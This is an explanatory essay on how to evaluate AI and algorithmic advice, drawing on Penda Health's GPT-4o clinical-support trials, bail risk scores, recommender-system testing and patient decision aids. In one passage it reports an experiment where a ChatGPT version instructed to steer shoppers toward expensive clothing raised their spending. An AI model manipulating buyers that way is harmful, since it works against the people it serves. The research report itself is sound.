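Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of academic training treat most patients without a doctor. In January 2025 it introduced a new version of AI Consult, a program that sends an officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points during a visit. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer can open or ignore. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing the visit, but can still leave the decision unchanged.

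One officer, Vyonne Njeri, described a case in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). A four-month-old boy had a fever and a stuffy nose, and Njeri thought he had a cold. She got a yellow alert to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who diagnosed a congenital heart defect.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics. Penda had randomly given the program to half the officers in each clinic. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which officers had the program, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits on five-point scales, where a score of 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. After a month's introduction, officers with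 the program made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7 to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7 to 18%). That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

The program had made less difference in the first month, when treatment errors were only 4% lower and the interval included zero. Penda tracked uptake by the share of visits in which the last alert on at least one part of the visit was still red. The program also ran silently for officers in the control group, so the two groups could be compared. At the start the share was 35 to 40% in both, so officers who could see the alerts were doing little about them. Penda then sped up the software, had colleagues coach the officers, and showed each officer how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% among officers with the program and stayed at 40% among the rest. Coaching probably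 helped, but Penda made several changes at about the same time, so the study can't separate their effects.

The ratings are a process measure, and the physicians often disagreed. Their kappa (agreement beyond chance) on whether a record contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29. They also saw only the written records. By the end of the study, officers with the program were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others, so it is hard to tell from the records whether they examined patients more thoroughly or only wrote more thorough notes.

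The published reductions imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the program. Yet when Penda called patients eight days after their visit, only 4.3% of that group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 3.8% of patients treated with the program, a difference well within chance. About 60% of patients didn't answer, so neither figure is very reliable, but most of the errors seem to have had no effect that patients noticed within a week.

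Some outcomes can look better when care is worse. Korom and colleagues found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere when the physicians judged their medication inappropriate (7.9%) than when they judged it appropriate (12.3%). Patients who expect medicine may be satisfied when they get it, whether or not they need it. If Penda had graded its officers by how many patients went elsewhere, it might have rewarded unnecessary prescriptions.

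### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial that began four days after that study ended and was designed to measure patients' outcomes. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to use the program and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Officers received no extra incentives to use the advice. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial.

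The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or hospital care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Two Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event, and a third decided when they disagreed.

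Physicians also rated 2,000 of the records and again preferred those written with the program. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34).

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose officers had the program (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose officers did not (2.0%). From these counts alone, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with the program. But after adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds were 23% lower with the program (odds ratio 0.77).

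The two figures can point in opposite directions because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the program and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. The table combines those patient numbers with invented failure rates. In this example, failures are four times as common at Zimmerman as at Pipeline, and the program prevents a quarter of them at both.

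| Clinic | Patients without program | Failure rate | Patients with program | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 401 | 4% | 1,088 | 3% |
| Pipeline | 585 | 1% | 90 | 0.75% |
| Both | 986 | 2.2% | 1,178 | 2.8% |

The program helps at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with it because most of the patients treated with it are at the clinic where failures are common. Similarly, if one officer with the program had many failures, the raw rate would attribute them all to the program, while an adjusted model would attribute some of them to the officer.

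The adjusted estimate is the better guide when groups are this uneven, but it depends on the statistical model. The model had to account for differences between 103 officers using only 196 failures, fewer than two per officer. Also adjusting for patients' age, sex, diagnosis and other factors gave a similar odds ratio of 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). The estimates for individual clinics favoured the program at 14 of 16, but this agreement is weaker support than it would be if the model did not pull the clinics' results towards each other.

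The 95% interval for the main estimate runs from 0.55 to 1.08. The researchers sized the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, an odds ratio of about 0.49, and the interval excludes an effect that large. It also excludes an increase in the odds of more than 8%, but is compatible with no effect or with preventing a quarter of failures. In absolute terms, the best estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. If that estimate were correct and held for all of Penda's 400,000 visits a year, the program would prevent 2,000 failures annually. That would be worthwhile at four cents per patient, but confirming it would take a trial of more than 100,000 people.

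The trial provides even less evidence about rare harms. Fourteen patients in the program's group and 17 in the other died or went to hospital, and the interval for the program's effect on the odds of either outcome runs from a 70% reduction to nearly a doubling.

### Where an effect can be lost

The program prevents a treatment failure only if an officer's plan has a flaw, the model notices it, the officer changes the plan, and the patient follows the new plan. The benefit appears in the results only if the original flaw would have led to a failure within 14 days.

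Expert physicians reviewed 1,000 cases with a red alert and judged the model's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. They considered it unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42.

Officers fully followed the advice in only 195 of those cases, followed it partly in 573, and did not follow it at all in 232. Even if all 195 fully followed alerts were good, officers didn't fully follow at least 723 of the 918 good ones. The experts also judged that the officer's choice to follow or ignore the advice was not justified in 716 cases. In at least 521 of these, the officer must have set aside some or all of the advice. Much of the possible benefit was therefore lost because of how officers responded to the alerts.

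The 2025 study suggests some reasons. Some officers wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so the advice came too late. Others found it awkward to reverse a plan they had just explained. Sometimes the officer had a good reason to disagree. One complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep pills down. Experts who read only the record may miss reasons that weren't written down, so 716 may be too high.

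In the 2025 study, an infant with low oxygen died after the program's recommendation to give oxygen went unheeded. It is unclear whether the officer saw the alerts, which were unreliable at that early stage. A newer model than GPT-4o might give better advice, but that wouldn't help if the officer didn't see it or act on it.

It is also unclear how much the officers' decisions improved. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* bases the claim in its title mainly on ratings of records, and officers could copy the program's suggestions into their notes. Measures of specific decisions showed less improvement. Among 315 patients with a fever, officers with the program handled antibiotics correctly in 42% of cases, compared with 46% for officers without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Officers with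 the program were also no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or start treatment for it. The one sign of a real change in prescribing was that spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower with the program (4 to 25 cents).

Better decisions may not have affected the main outcome either. About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, so there was little room for improvement. Two weeks is also too short to see the benefit of controlling blood pressure. If Njeri had sent the boy with the heart defect home, he might well have recovered from his cold within 14 days, and the visit would have counted as a success.

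The officers without the program may have benefited from it too. Some may have had it during the 2025 study, which ended just before the trial began. In that study, the share of visits where an officer's first entry on some part of the visit triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that officers learned to avoid common mistakes. Those who kept these habits after losing the program would have narrowed the gap between the groups. Officers in the two groups also worked in the same clinics and could share what they had learned.

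### Judges and risk scores

In Dane County, Wisconsin, soon after someone is arrested, a judge decides whether to release them on a signed promise to return to court or to require cash bail. Some American courts give judges a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. It uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released, and a formula turns the predictions into a recommendation.

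Comparing only the number of new arrests with and without the score would be misleading. If the score led the judge to demand cash bail from everyone, new arrests would probably fall, because people in jail have little opportunity to commit new crimes. Many people who would have caused no trouble would also be jailed. A fair test has to count both harmful releases and unnecessary detentions, but nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved after an unconditional release.

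In *Does AI help humans make better decisions* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues solve part of this problem by randomising whether the judge sees the recommendation in each case. They count cash bail as a mistake if the person would not have committed a new crime after release, and they count release as a mistake if the person does commit one. The table gives invented results for 1,000 cases in each group.

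| | Released, no new crime | Released, new crime | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 550 | 150 | 300 |
| Judge with score | 530 | 120 | 350 |

With the score, the judge makes 30 fewer mistaken releases. The researchers can also work out the difference in mistaken bail decisions between the two groups, even though they don't know the number in either group. Because they assigned cases at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime if released. Each of these people either goes free or gets cash bail by mistake. If the judge releases 20 fewer of them with the score, about 20 more must have received cash bail by mistake. The score therefore prevents 30 mistakes and causes about 20, for a net gain of about 10 if both kinds are equally bad.

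This reasoning requires that the score affect people only through the judge's decision. It would fail if the judge told defendants their scores and this changed how they behaved. Seeing the score in one case must also not affect the judge's decisions in other cases. The same risk led the Penda researchers to randomise officers instead of patients. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this second assumption more plausible.

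The same data can partly show what would happen if the recommendation replaced the judge, even though no court tried this. Only the cases where the two disagree matter, because when they agree they are right or wrong together. Suppose the recommendation calls for cash bail for 200 of the 700 people whom the judge alone released, and 50 of those 200 committed new crimes. Following it would prevent 50 mistakes but add 150, for a net increase of 100. Suppose it would also release 60 of the 300 people to whom the judge gave cash bail. Nobody knows how those 60 would have behaved if released. Releasing them would correct 60 mistakes if none of them had committed a crime, and add 60 if all of them had. The recommendation would therefore make between 40 and 160 more mistakes than the judge. Combining information from both randomised groups can narrow this range.

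In the real experiment, Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those enrolled. Seeing the recommendation increased the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the rate of either kind of mistake.

Following the recommendation alone would have led to needless cash bail considerably more often than the judge's decisions did. Overall, the judge's decisions were clearly better if a needless demand for cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new crime. Below that ratio, the data were inconclusive, but the recommendation was not clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried. Llama 3, given the same information, was also harsher than the judge.

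These results are interim, and whether a decision counts as a mistake depends only on what would happen after release. Cash bail therefore counts as correct for anyone who would otherwise commit a crime, even though some people pay it and commit one anyway. Judging a decision by what would happen under both options would require stronger assumptions.

### Trials that found benefit or harm

Two hospital trials found that advice improved patients' outcomes. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), a program read the heart tracings of 15,965 hospital patients and, for one group, warned physicians about those at high risk of death. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reports that 3.6% of patients in the group with warnings died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others. The reduction was mainly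 among patients whose tracings the program had classified as high risk, as one would expect if the warnings were responsible.

The difference is 7 deaths per 1,000 patients, only slightly larger than the best estimate of 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 at Penda. The heart trial could detect a difference of this size partly because it had more patients and randomised them individually. But the physicians in that trial could have applied what they learned from the warnings to patients in the control group, which would make the measured benefit too small.

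The other trial tested a system that analyses brain scans and recommends treatment after a stroke. *AI-guided stroke system cut new vascular events by 27%* (2026) reports that, among 21,603 patients at 77 Chinese hospitals, the system reduced strokes, heart attacks and deaths from vascular disease over 12 months. These patients had a serious illness with a known risk of recurrence. The patients at Penda had everything from colds to high blood pressure, and two weeks of follow-up was often too short for a better decision to affect their health.

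An AI adviser helped some small-business owners in Kenya and seems to have harmed others. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a trial, run from May to November 2023, in which half the owners received an adviser based on GPT-4 that they could ask anything over WhatsApp. The other half received an online training guide. The 640 owners ran businesses such as food stalls, farms and car washes, as the researchers explain in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

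On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing poorly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. Both groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, so grading the text alone would not have revealed this difference.

Owners of weaker businesses more often followed generic advice to cut prices or advertise, which reduced their margins or raised their costs without bringing in enough new customers. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their circumstances. One who ran a car wash began selling cold drinks to waiting customers, and the owner of an internet café rented out gaming accessories. These choices plausibly explain the difference in results, but the explanation is less certain than the difference itself, because the researchers randomised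 who had the adviser, while the owners chose which advice to follow. Owners of struggling businesses might also have recognised that the more specific ideas were better but had less money or time to try them.

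## Recommender systems: logged choices and live tests

The trials in clinics and courts took months to collect a few thousand decisions, but a large online shop can record that many in minutes. Shops, streaming services and news sites use recommender systems, which are programs that choose the items each person sees, and log what people then click, watch or buy. Few other kinds of advice leave such a full record of the decisions that follow. Developers still usually test a new recommender without showing its recommendations to anyone.

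### Predicting the hidden item

Suppose a camping shop's records show that a customer bought a tent, a sleeping bag and a lamp. In the standard offline test, a researcher hides the lamp, gives the recommender the other two purchases and has it list ten recommendations. The recommender gets credit if the lamp is on the list. A common score is recall, the share of hidden items that appear in the lists.

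Testing a recommender against logged choices is reference-based evaluation, with the customer's recorded choice as the reference answer. The recommender gets no credit for suggesting a stove that the customer would have liked better but never saw. Otero and Parapar (2026) explain in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* that the test counts every item without a recorded response as irrelevant. Most recorded responses are to popular items, so the test favours recommenders that suggest those.

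Past recommendations also affect the log. If the shop's old system put lamps on the front page, many customers will have bought lamps, and a new system that suggests lamps will score well. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) calls this exposure bias. The bias can also arise from competition between items, since a stove gets fewer clicks next to a best-seller than next to an unpopular item.

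The offline test can be very misleading, as an early live comparison on a Swiss news site showed. In *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch* (2014), Garcin, Faltings and colleagues found that recommending the most popular stories was the best strategy offline but the worst live, probably because readers find those stories without help. A system that adapted to each reader during the visit raised the click rate by up to 35%.

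*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) measured how much of the problem comes from missing responses. It compared the standard test with two unusually complete datasets. In one, 51 users of the film site MovieLens rated their interest in films that several recommenders suggested. The other covers 1,411 people and 3,327 short videos on the Chinese video app Kuaishou, and records how much of nearly every video each person watched.

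On the film data, the researchers ranked 97 versions of common recommenders by how well their top ten picks matched users' strongest interests. The standard test's ranking agreed with this one only weakly, with a Kendall's τ of at most 0.29, so it ordered at most about 65% of pairs correctly. The version of the test that agreed best placed the top two recommenders 40th and 38th. On the video data, τ ranged from −0.17 to −0.59 across versions of the test, so the standard test ordered most pairs wrongly. That reversal may not be typical, because the video data lacked time order and some models treated the share of a video watched as a rating. But a researcher with only the usual data couldn't tell whether the standard test was ordering most pairs correctly or wrongly.

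Offline testing is still the dominant method, partly because few academics have access to a live platform, according to *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026).

### Estimating what another rule would have achieved

Off-policy evaluation uses logged data to estimate how a different recommendation rule would have performed. The log must record how people responded to each item shown and how likely the old rule was to show it. The old rule therefore has to choose items partly at random.

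Suppose the old rule shows each visitor a tent with 90% probability and a stove with 10%. Of 1,000 visitors, 900 see the tent and 45 of them click, while 100 see the stove and 10 click, for an overall click rate of 5.5%. A proposed rule would show the tent 20% of the time and the stove 80%. To estimate its click rate, an evaluator weights each click by the new probability of showing that item divided by the old one. A click on the tent counts as 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and a click on the stove counts as 0.8/0.1, or 8. The weighted clicks add up to 10 + 80 = 90, so the estimated click rate is 9%.

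This is the inverse-propensity estimate. For n visits, it is

(1/n) × Σ r × π_new(a|x) / π_old(a|x),

where a is the item shown, x is what the system knew about the visitor, r is the result (here 1 for a click and 0 otherwise), and π is the probability of showing that item to that visitor. With only two items and fixed odds, the evaluator could simply have combined the two click rates. The weights become necessary when the odds differ from visitor to visitor, as they do with personalised recommendations.

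The estimate is correct on average as long as the old rule sometimes showed each item the new rule might show. If the old rule never showed the stove, the log contains no data on how people would respond to it, just as court records don't show what detained people would have done if released.

Rarely shown items make the estimate imprecise. In the example, most of the total comes from 10 clicks, and the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, about the same as in a live test of the new rule on only 130 visitors. If the old rule had shown the stove to only 10 of the 1,000 visitors, each click on the stove would count 80 times, and there would be a 35% chance that none of the 10 would click.

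One remedy is clipping, which caps the weights. Another is the doubly robust estimate, which starts from a model's predicted click rates. If the model predicts 5% for the tent and 8% for the stove, the predicted rate for the new rule is 7.4%. The evaluator then adds the weighted average of the model's errors on the logged visits. The table shows the estimates for a new rule whose true click rate is 9%, when the old rule's rate is about 5%.

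| Clicks on the stove (10 visitors) | Inverse-propensity | Clipped at 20 | Doubly robust | Doubly robust, clipped at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 9% | 3% | 9% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 17% | 5% | 17% | 9.8% |

Clipping narrows the range but lowers the average estimate to 3%, so the shop would probably reject a rule that nearly doubles its click rate. The bias is worst for items that the new rule shows much more often than the old rule does, which are often the reason the new rule is better.

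The doubly robust estimate is correct on average if either the recorded probabilities or the model's predictions are right. But its range here is as wide as before, because knowing that 8% of visitors will click does little to predict which ones will. If the shop also clips the weights, the range narrows and the average is 7.8%, but the estimate then depends heavily on the model. If the model had predicted 2% for the stove, the average would have been 4.2%, and the shop would again have rejected the better rule.

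In practice the weights can be far more extreme, because recommenders usually show ranked lists, and 100 products make more than 10^19 different lists of ten. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) examined this problem at the advertising company Criteo. In one comparison, the limit on the weights had to be below 100 to keep the variance low enough, but above 10^23 to guarantee a small enough bias.

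Gilotte and colleagues then checked several estimates against the results of 39 live tests. The clipped estimate had a correlation of −0.15 with the live results, with wide uncertainty, and missed 64% of the real improvements. Dividing by the sum of the clipped weights raised the correlation to 0.24 and reduced the missed improvements to 33%. This correction assumes that recommendations affected by clipping would have done about as well as the rest. In their example of how this assumption can fail, a new rule raises the average result from 10 to 12 for the tenth of customers who are registered, and leaves it at 1 for everyone else. The overall average rises from 1.9 to 2.1, but if clipping affects only the registered customers, the estimate can be 1.8. Making the correction separately for each visit worked best, with a correlation of 0.49 and 16% of improvements missed. Even then, only 56%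 of the changes that looked like improvements offline were improvements live.

The same problem is worse for written advice. Two language models will almost never give the same answer word for word, so a log of one model's answers contains hardly any that the other would give. An evaluator could group answers by what they recommend, such as refinancing or keeping the old loan, but this assumes that the wording doesn't affect what people do.

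### Live tests

In a live test, usually called an A/B test, a platform randomly divides its users into groups, gives each group a different recommender and compares how the groups behave. Random assignment removes the need for weights. The platform also observes how people respond to items the old system would never have shown them.

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, summarise a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They report that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, and that these typically last between three days and three months. The tests need many users because most changes have small effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the click rate from 5% to 5.05%, a shop needs about 3 million visitors in each group.

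Companies therefore use offline estimates to decide which ideas to test live, a process that *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes as a funnel. Gilotte and colleagues argue that, for this purpose, missing a real improvement is worse than a false alarm. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary live test, but companies never test an improvement live if they reject it offline.

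Live tests can also be wrong about which algorithm is better. When an evaluator compares two algorithms using the same log, chance events in the log tend to push both estimates in the same direction, so the errors partly cancel out in the comparison. A live test tries each algorithm on a different group of people, so errors from chance differences between the groups don't cancel this way. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) shows that live tests can therefore choose the worse algorithm more often than offline evaluation does.

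*Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) describes how the German retailer OTTO tested how well offline scores predict live results. OTTO's recommender could put more weight on predicting clicks or on predicting orders. For two weeks in 2024, OTTO gave each of five random groups of users a different setting and recorded 26.5 million impressions. A 1% increase in offline recall predicted a 0.9% increase in the click rate. Offline and live results agreed much more closely than Garcin and colleagues found, but OTTO compared five settings of one model, so its test provides little evidence about whether recall can rank very different recommenders.

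### Clicks and what people want

At OTTO, the same 1% increase in recall predicted a 0.2% fall in the share of clicks that led to a purchase. Total sales still rose because the extra clicks outweighed this fall. The choice of measure can therefore change which recommender looks best. Clicks and purchases show what people decided, but not whether they were glad of it afterwards.

What people engage with on social media can differ from what they say they want, so an evaluator who counts only engagement can miss how a ranking affects them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking, which favoured posts likely to attract engagement such as likes and replies, with a list that showed the newest posts first. Twitter's ranking showed people more posts that angrily attacked their political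 opponents, and people said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. They also did not prefer the political posts it selected.

Asking people what they want also has problems. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by users' stated preferences, angry and hostile posts became less common, but the ranking may also have shown people more posts that agreed with their existing views. People may sincerely prefer such posts even if reading them doesn't make them better informed.

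Returns give some indication of whether buyers were satisfied. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant in Online Shopping*, Wang, Huang and colleagues tested a chat assistant that answered shoppers' questions during live sales broadcasts. Sales rose by 3.00% and the rate of returns fell by 12.55%, which suggests that more buyers got what they expected. Higher sales alone would be weaker evidence of this, since they could come from better matches or from a more persuasive pitch. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), which covers seven field experiments on a large shopping platform, therefore provides more evidence about the seller's gains than the buyers'.

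### Predicting long-term effects

Platforms care about results over months or years but usually have to decide within weeks. They therefore use surrogates, early measures that stand in for later ones. Suppose that in past records, users who visited on one extra day in their first week were active on three extra days six months later. If a new recommender leads the average user to visit on 0.01 more days in the first week, the platform predicts 0.03 more active days six months later.

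This prediction is valid only if the extra early visits cause the later activity and the recommender affects later activity only through those visits. The first condition often fails because people with more free time visit more both now and later. In a 21-month experiment that varied the number of advertisements on the music service Pandora, methods based on ordinary records often misjudged the long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong, according to Sigerson and colleagues. They also warn that a platform can make a surrogate unreliable by targeting it directly. For example, sending everyone a notification every seven days would increase weekly visits without improving the service.

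Most of the experts at the workshop preferred a simple surrogate, the same outcome measured earlier. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues checked this approach at Netflix in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023). Conclusions from 14 days of data agreed with those from day 63 about 95% of the time. But the early data identified only 65 to 79% of the changes that looked worth launching on day 63. Agreement can be high despite these misses because most changes aren't worth launching. If one change in ten is worth launching, missing 30% of those changes produces disagreement in only 3% of all cases.

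The experts considered it rare for an effect to change direction over time. Sigerson and colleagues list several cases in which it did.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook turned off some of its quality filters, including one for clickbait | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
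| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than without the change after three months |

All three changes affected the quality of what people saw, and the experts named quality as one of the areas where reversals are more common. This is a particular concern for evaluating advice, where quality is the main issue. Reversals may also be less rare than they seem, because platforms tend to stop experiments that show large early effects, so nobody finds out whether a change that looked bad at first would have turned out well.

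Even a perfect surrogate predicts only the outcome the platform has chosen, usually continued use or revenue. People may keep using a service because it helps them or out of habit.

### Whether people chose better

To find out whether a recommendation improved someone's choice, a researcher needs to know, independently of the recommender, what that person values. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, measured this in an experiment with 284 people. Each participant first named the sure amount they would accept in place of an even chance of winning $10. Schleef calculated from this how much they would value other lotteries, which paid $0, $5 or $10. Participants then chose lotteries from ranked lists of ten. One algorithm ranked the lotteries only by their value to the participant, while the other also favoured those that would cost a platform less.

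Risk-neutral participants chose lotteries worth about $6 on average with the honest ranking and about $0.70 less with the biased one. Some common measures would not have detected this loss. Participants had to choose a lottery every time, so the number of "sales" was the same, and they took about 18 seconds per choice with either ranking. However, they chose the top item only 21.3% of the time when the ranking was biased, against 44.6% when it was honest. But when Schleef let them pay for a better chance of getting one algorithm or the other, the amount they paid was only weakly related to how much they stood to gain.

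In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) had 362 people from New York and New Jersey search thousands of live events in New York City and pick the one they most wanted to attend. One group used ordinary filters for date and type, another used an AI chat, and a third had both. To measure how much participants valued their pick, Allu and Kagan asked whether they would rather have a ticket to it or cash, for amounts from $0 to $50. One in 20 participants received whichever they had chosen at a randomly drawn amount, so everyone had good reason to answer honestly.

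| Search tool | Average value of chosen event | Satisfaction with event (out of 7) | Search time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | $27.93 | 5.88 | 2.75 |
| AI chat | $24.97 | 5.32 | 3.57 |
| Both | $30.44 | 6.04 | 2.91 |

People with only the chat valued their events less than people with both tools did. The difference in value between people with only the chat and people with only the filters could be due to chance, but people with only the chat were less satisfied and took longer than either of the other groups. Those looking for a specific artist, venue or team did just as well with the chat, so the problem was mainly with open-ended browsing. Without a menu, people often searched too narrowly or for kinds of events that weren't available. They also put their effort into writing requests and tended to pick one of the first results.

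More advanced models made no difference, but Allu and Kagan varied only the model that worded the replies. The same search process chose the events for every model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a better model could find better events. It also measured how much people valued a ticket in advance, not how much they enjoyed the event.

ProMarket, an online publication on competition and markets, describes a laboratory experiment in which 265 people had €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep the change. Those who used ChatGPT or Gemini spent more than those who used ordinary search, and the increase was largest with a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards expensive products. Differences in perceived product quality did not explain the extra spending. That makes it less likely that people were paying for something better, although perceived quality isn't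 the same as how well a garment fits or lasts.

In a field experiment, *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search?* found more favourable results for conventional recommendations, which led shoppers to products that were cheaper, suited their tastes better, or both. Price is independent of the recommendation algorithm, but the researchers based their measure of taste on the algorithm's scores, so that measure would share any mistakes the algorithm made about what people liked.

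Conversations with AI assistants often end before the person buys anything, so they provide less evidence of what people buy than a shop's records do. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) points out that a recommendation in a transcript is not evidence of a purchase. An evaluator would have to link the conversation to later purchases or ask the person what they did.

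The benefit to shoppers may also shrink once everyone uses the same assistant. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that evaluations should check whether consumers still gain after firms change their prices in response. An A/B test won't detect such changes if both groups pay the same prices. Schleef cites a study by Kaye in which personalised recommendations matched people with products they liked better. This made buyers less sensitive to price, and firms raised their prices enough to cancel out the benefit.

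## When the right choice depends on the person

Two people with equally painful knees are deciding whether to have the joint replaced. The operation would probably ease the pain, but it carries a small risk of complications and takes months to recover from. One of them wants to go hiking again and chooses surgery. The other cares for a disabled husband who can't manage alone, and chooses to keep taking painkillers. Both understand the options and have chosen sensibly, so an evaluator can't mark either decision as correct. Greubel and colleagues could mark a choice as correct in their fund experiment only because one provider paid more whatever the market did. If 60% of patients choose surgery with one adviser and 40% with another, those figures alone don't show which adviser is better.

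### Patient decision aids

Medical researchers have studied this problem mainly through patient decision aids. These are pamphlets, videos or websites that set out a decision, describe the benefits and harms of each option, and help patients work out what matters most to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants for Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. The trials covered 71 decisions, including joint replacement and cancer screening, and compared an aid with usual care, which could be general information or nothing.

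Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, by Stacey and colleagues, found that people who used an aid scored 11.9 points higher on knowledge, out of 100, and were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They were also 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values (95% interval 44 to 113%). This last result comes from 21 trials, and Stacey and colleagues are only moderately confident in it because few of the trials they reviewed measured it. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* cites an earlier edition of the review, which pooled 8 trials of aids with explicit exercises about values and found an increase of only 25%.

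### Measuring the match

*Common methods of measuring ‘informed choice’ in screening participation* (Ghanouni, Renzi and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual way to measure an informed choice about screening. Researchers test what people know about the screening, ask whether they are for or against it, and record whether they attend. They count a person's choice as informed if the person passes the knowledge test and their attendance fits their attitude.

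The share of people judged to have made an informed choice depends heavily on the pass mark for knowledge. In one study with 13 knowledge questions, it fell from 88% to 19% as the researchers raised the pass mark from 8 to 13. Researchers also have to decide which facts people need to know. Breast screening can lead to overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have caused problems. Some people consider this essential information, while others would rather not hear about it. Experts also disagree about how often overdiagnosis happens, so the correct answer to a question about its frequency is open to dispute.

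Combining knowledge and values in one score can hide what an aid changed. Suppose 80 of 100 people choose in line with their attitudes, and 40 of those 80 pass the knowledge test, so 40% of the group have made an informed choice. If an aid helps another 30 of the 80 to pass, the figure rises to 70%, a 75% increase, although nobody has changed their decision. Ghanouni and colleagues recommend treating informed choice as a set of separate outcomes and publishing the results for each knowledge question.

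People's stated values can also be a poor guide to what they want. In *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, about 800 patients rated what would matter to them in end-of-life care. The median rating was 10 out of 10 both for living as long as possible and for being as comfortable as possible, although patients may have to choose between them. Some ratings were almost unrelated to the treatments patients preferred. If a patient rates everything a 10, an evaluator can't use the ratings to tell which treatment fits.

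Some aids ask patients to rate what matters to them and then show how well each option fits their ratings. If an evaluator uses similar ratings to measure how well patients' choices match their values, such an aid will probably appear to work well. The meta-analysis *Clarifying Values* found that aids of this kind seemed to have an advantage, but cautioned that this may be because the method and the measure are similar. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, found that an exercise of this general type improved the match but didn't make patients feel clearer about their values or less torn about the decision. The patients may have chosen better without noticing, or the exercise may mainly have improved their scores on the measure.

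For some decisions, people's choices already match their values so often that a decision aid can hardly improve the rate. *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making* found only one study that measured this, in which 94.2% of people with an aid and 92.7% of those without one chose in line with their values.

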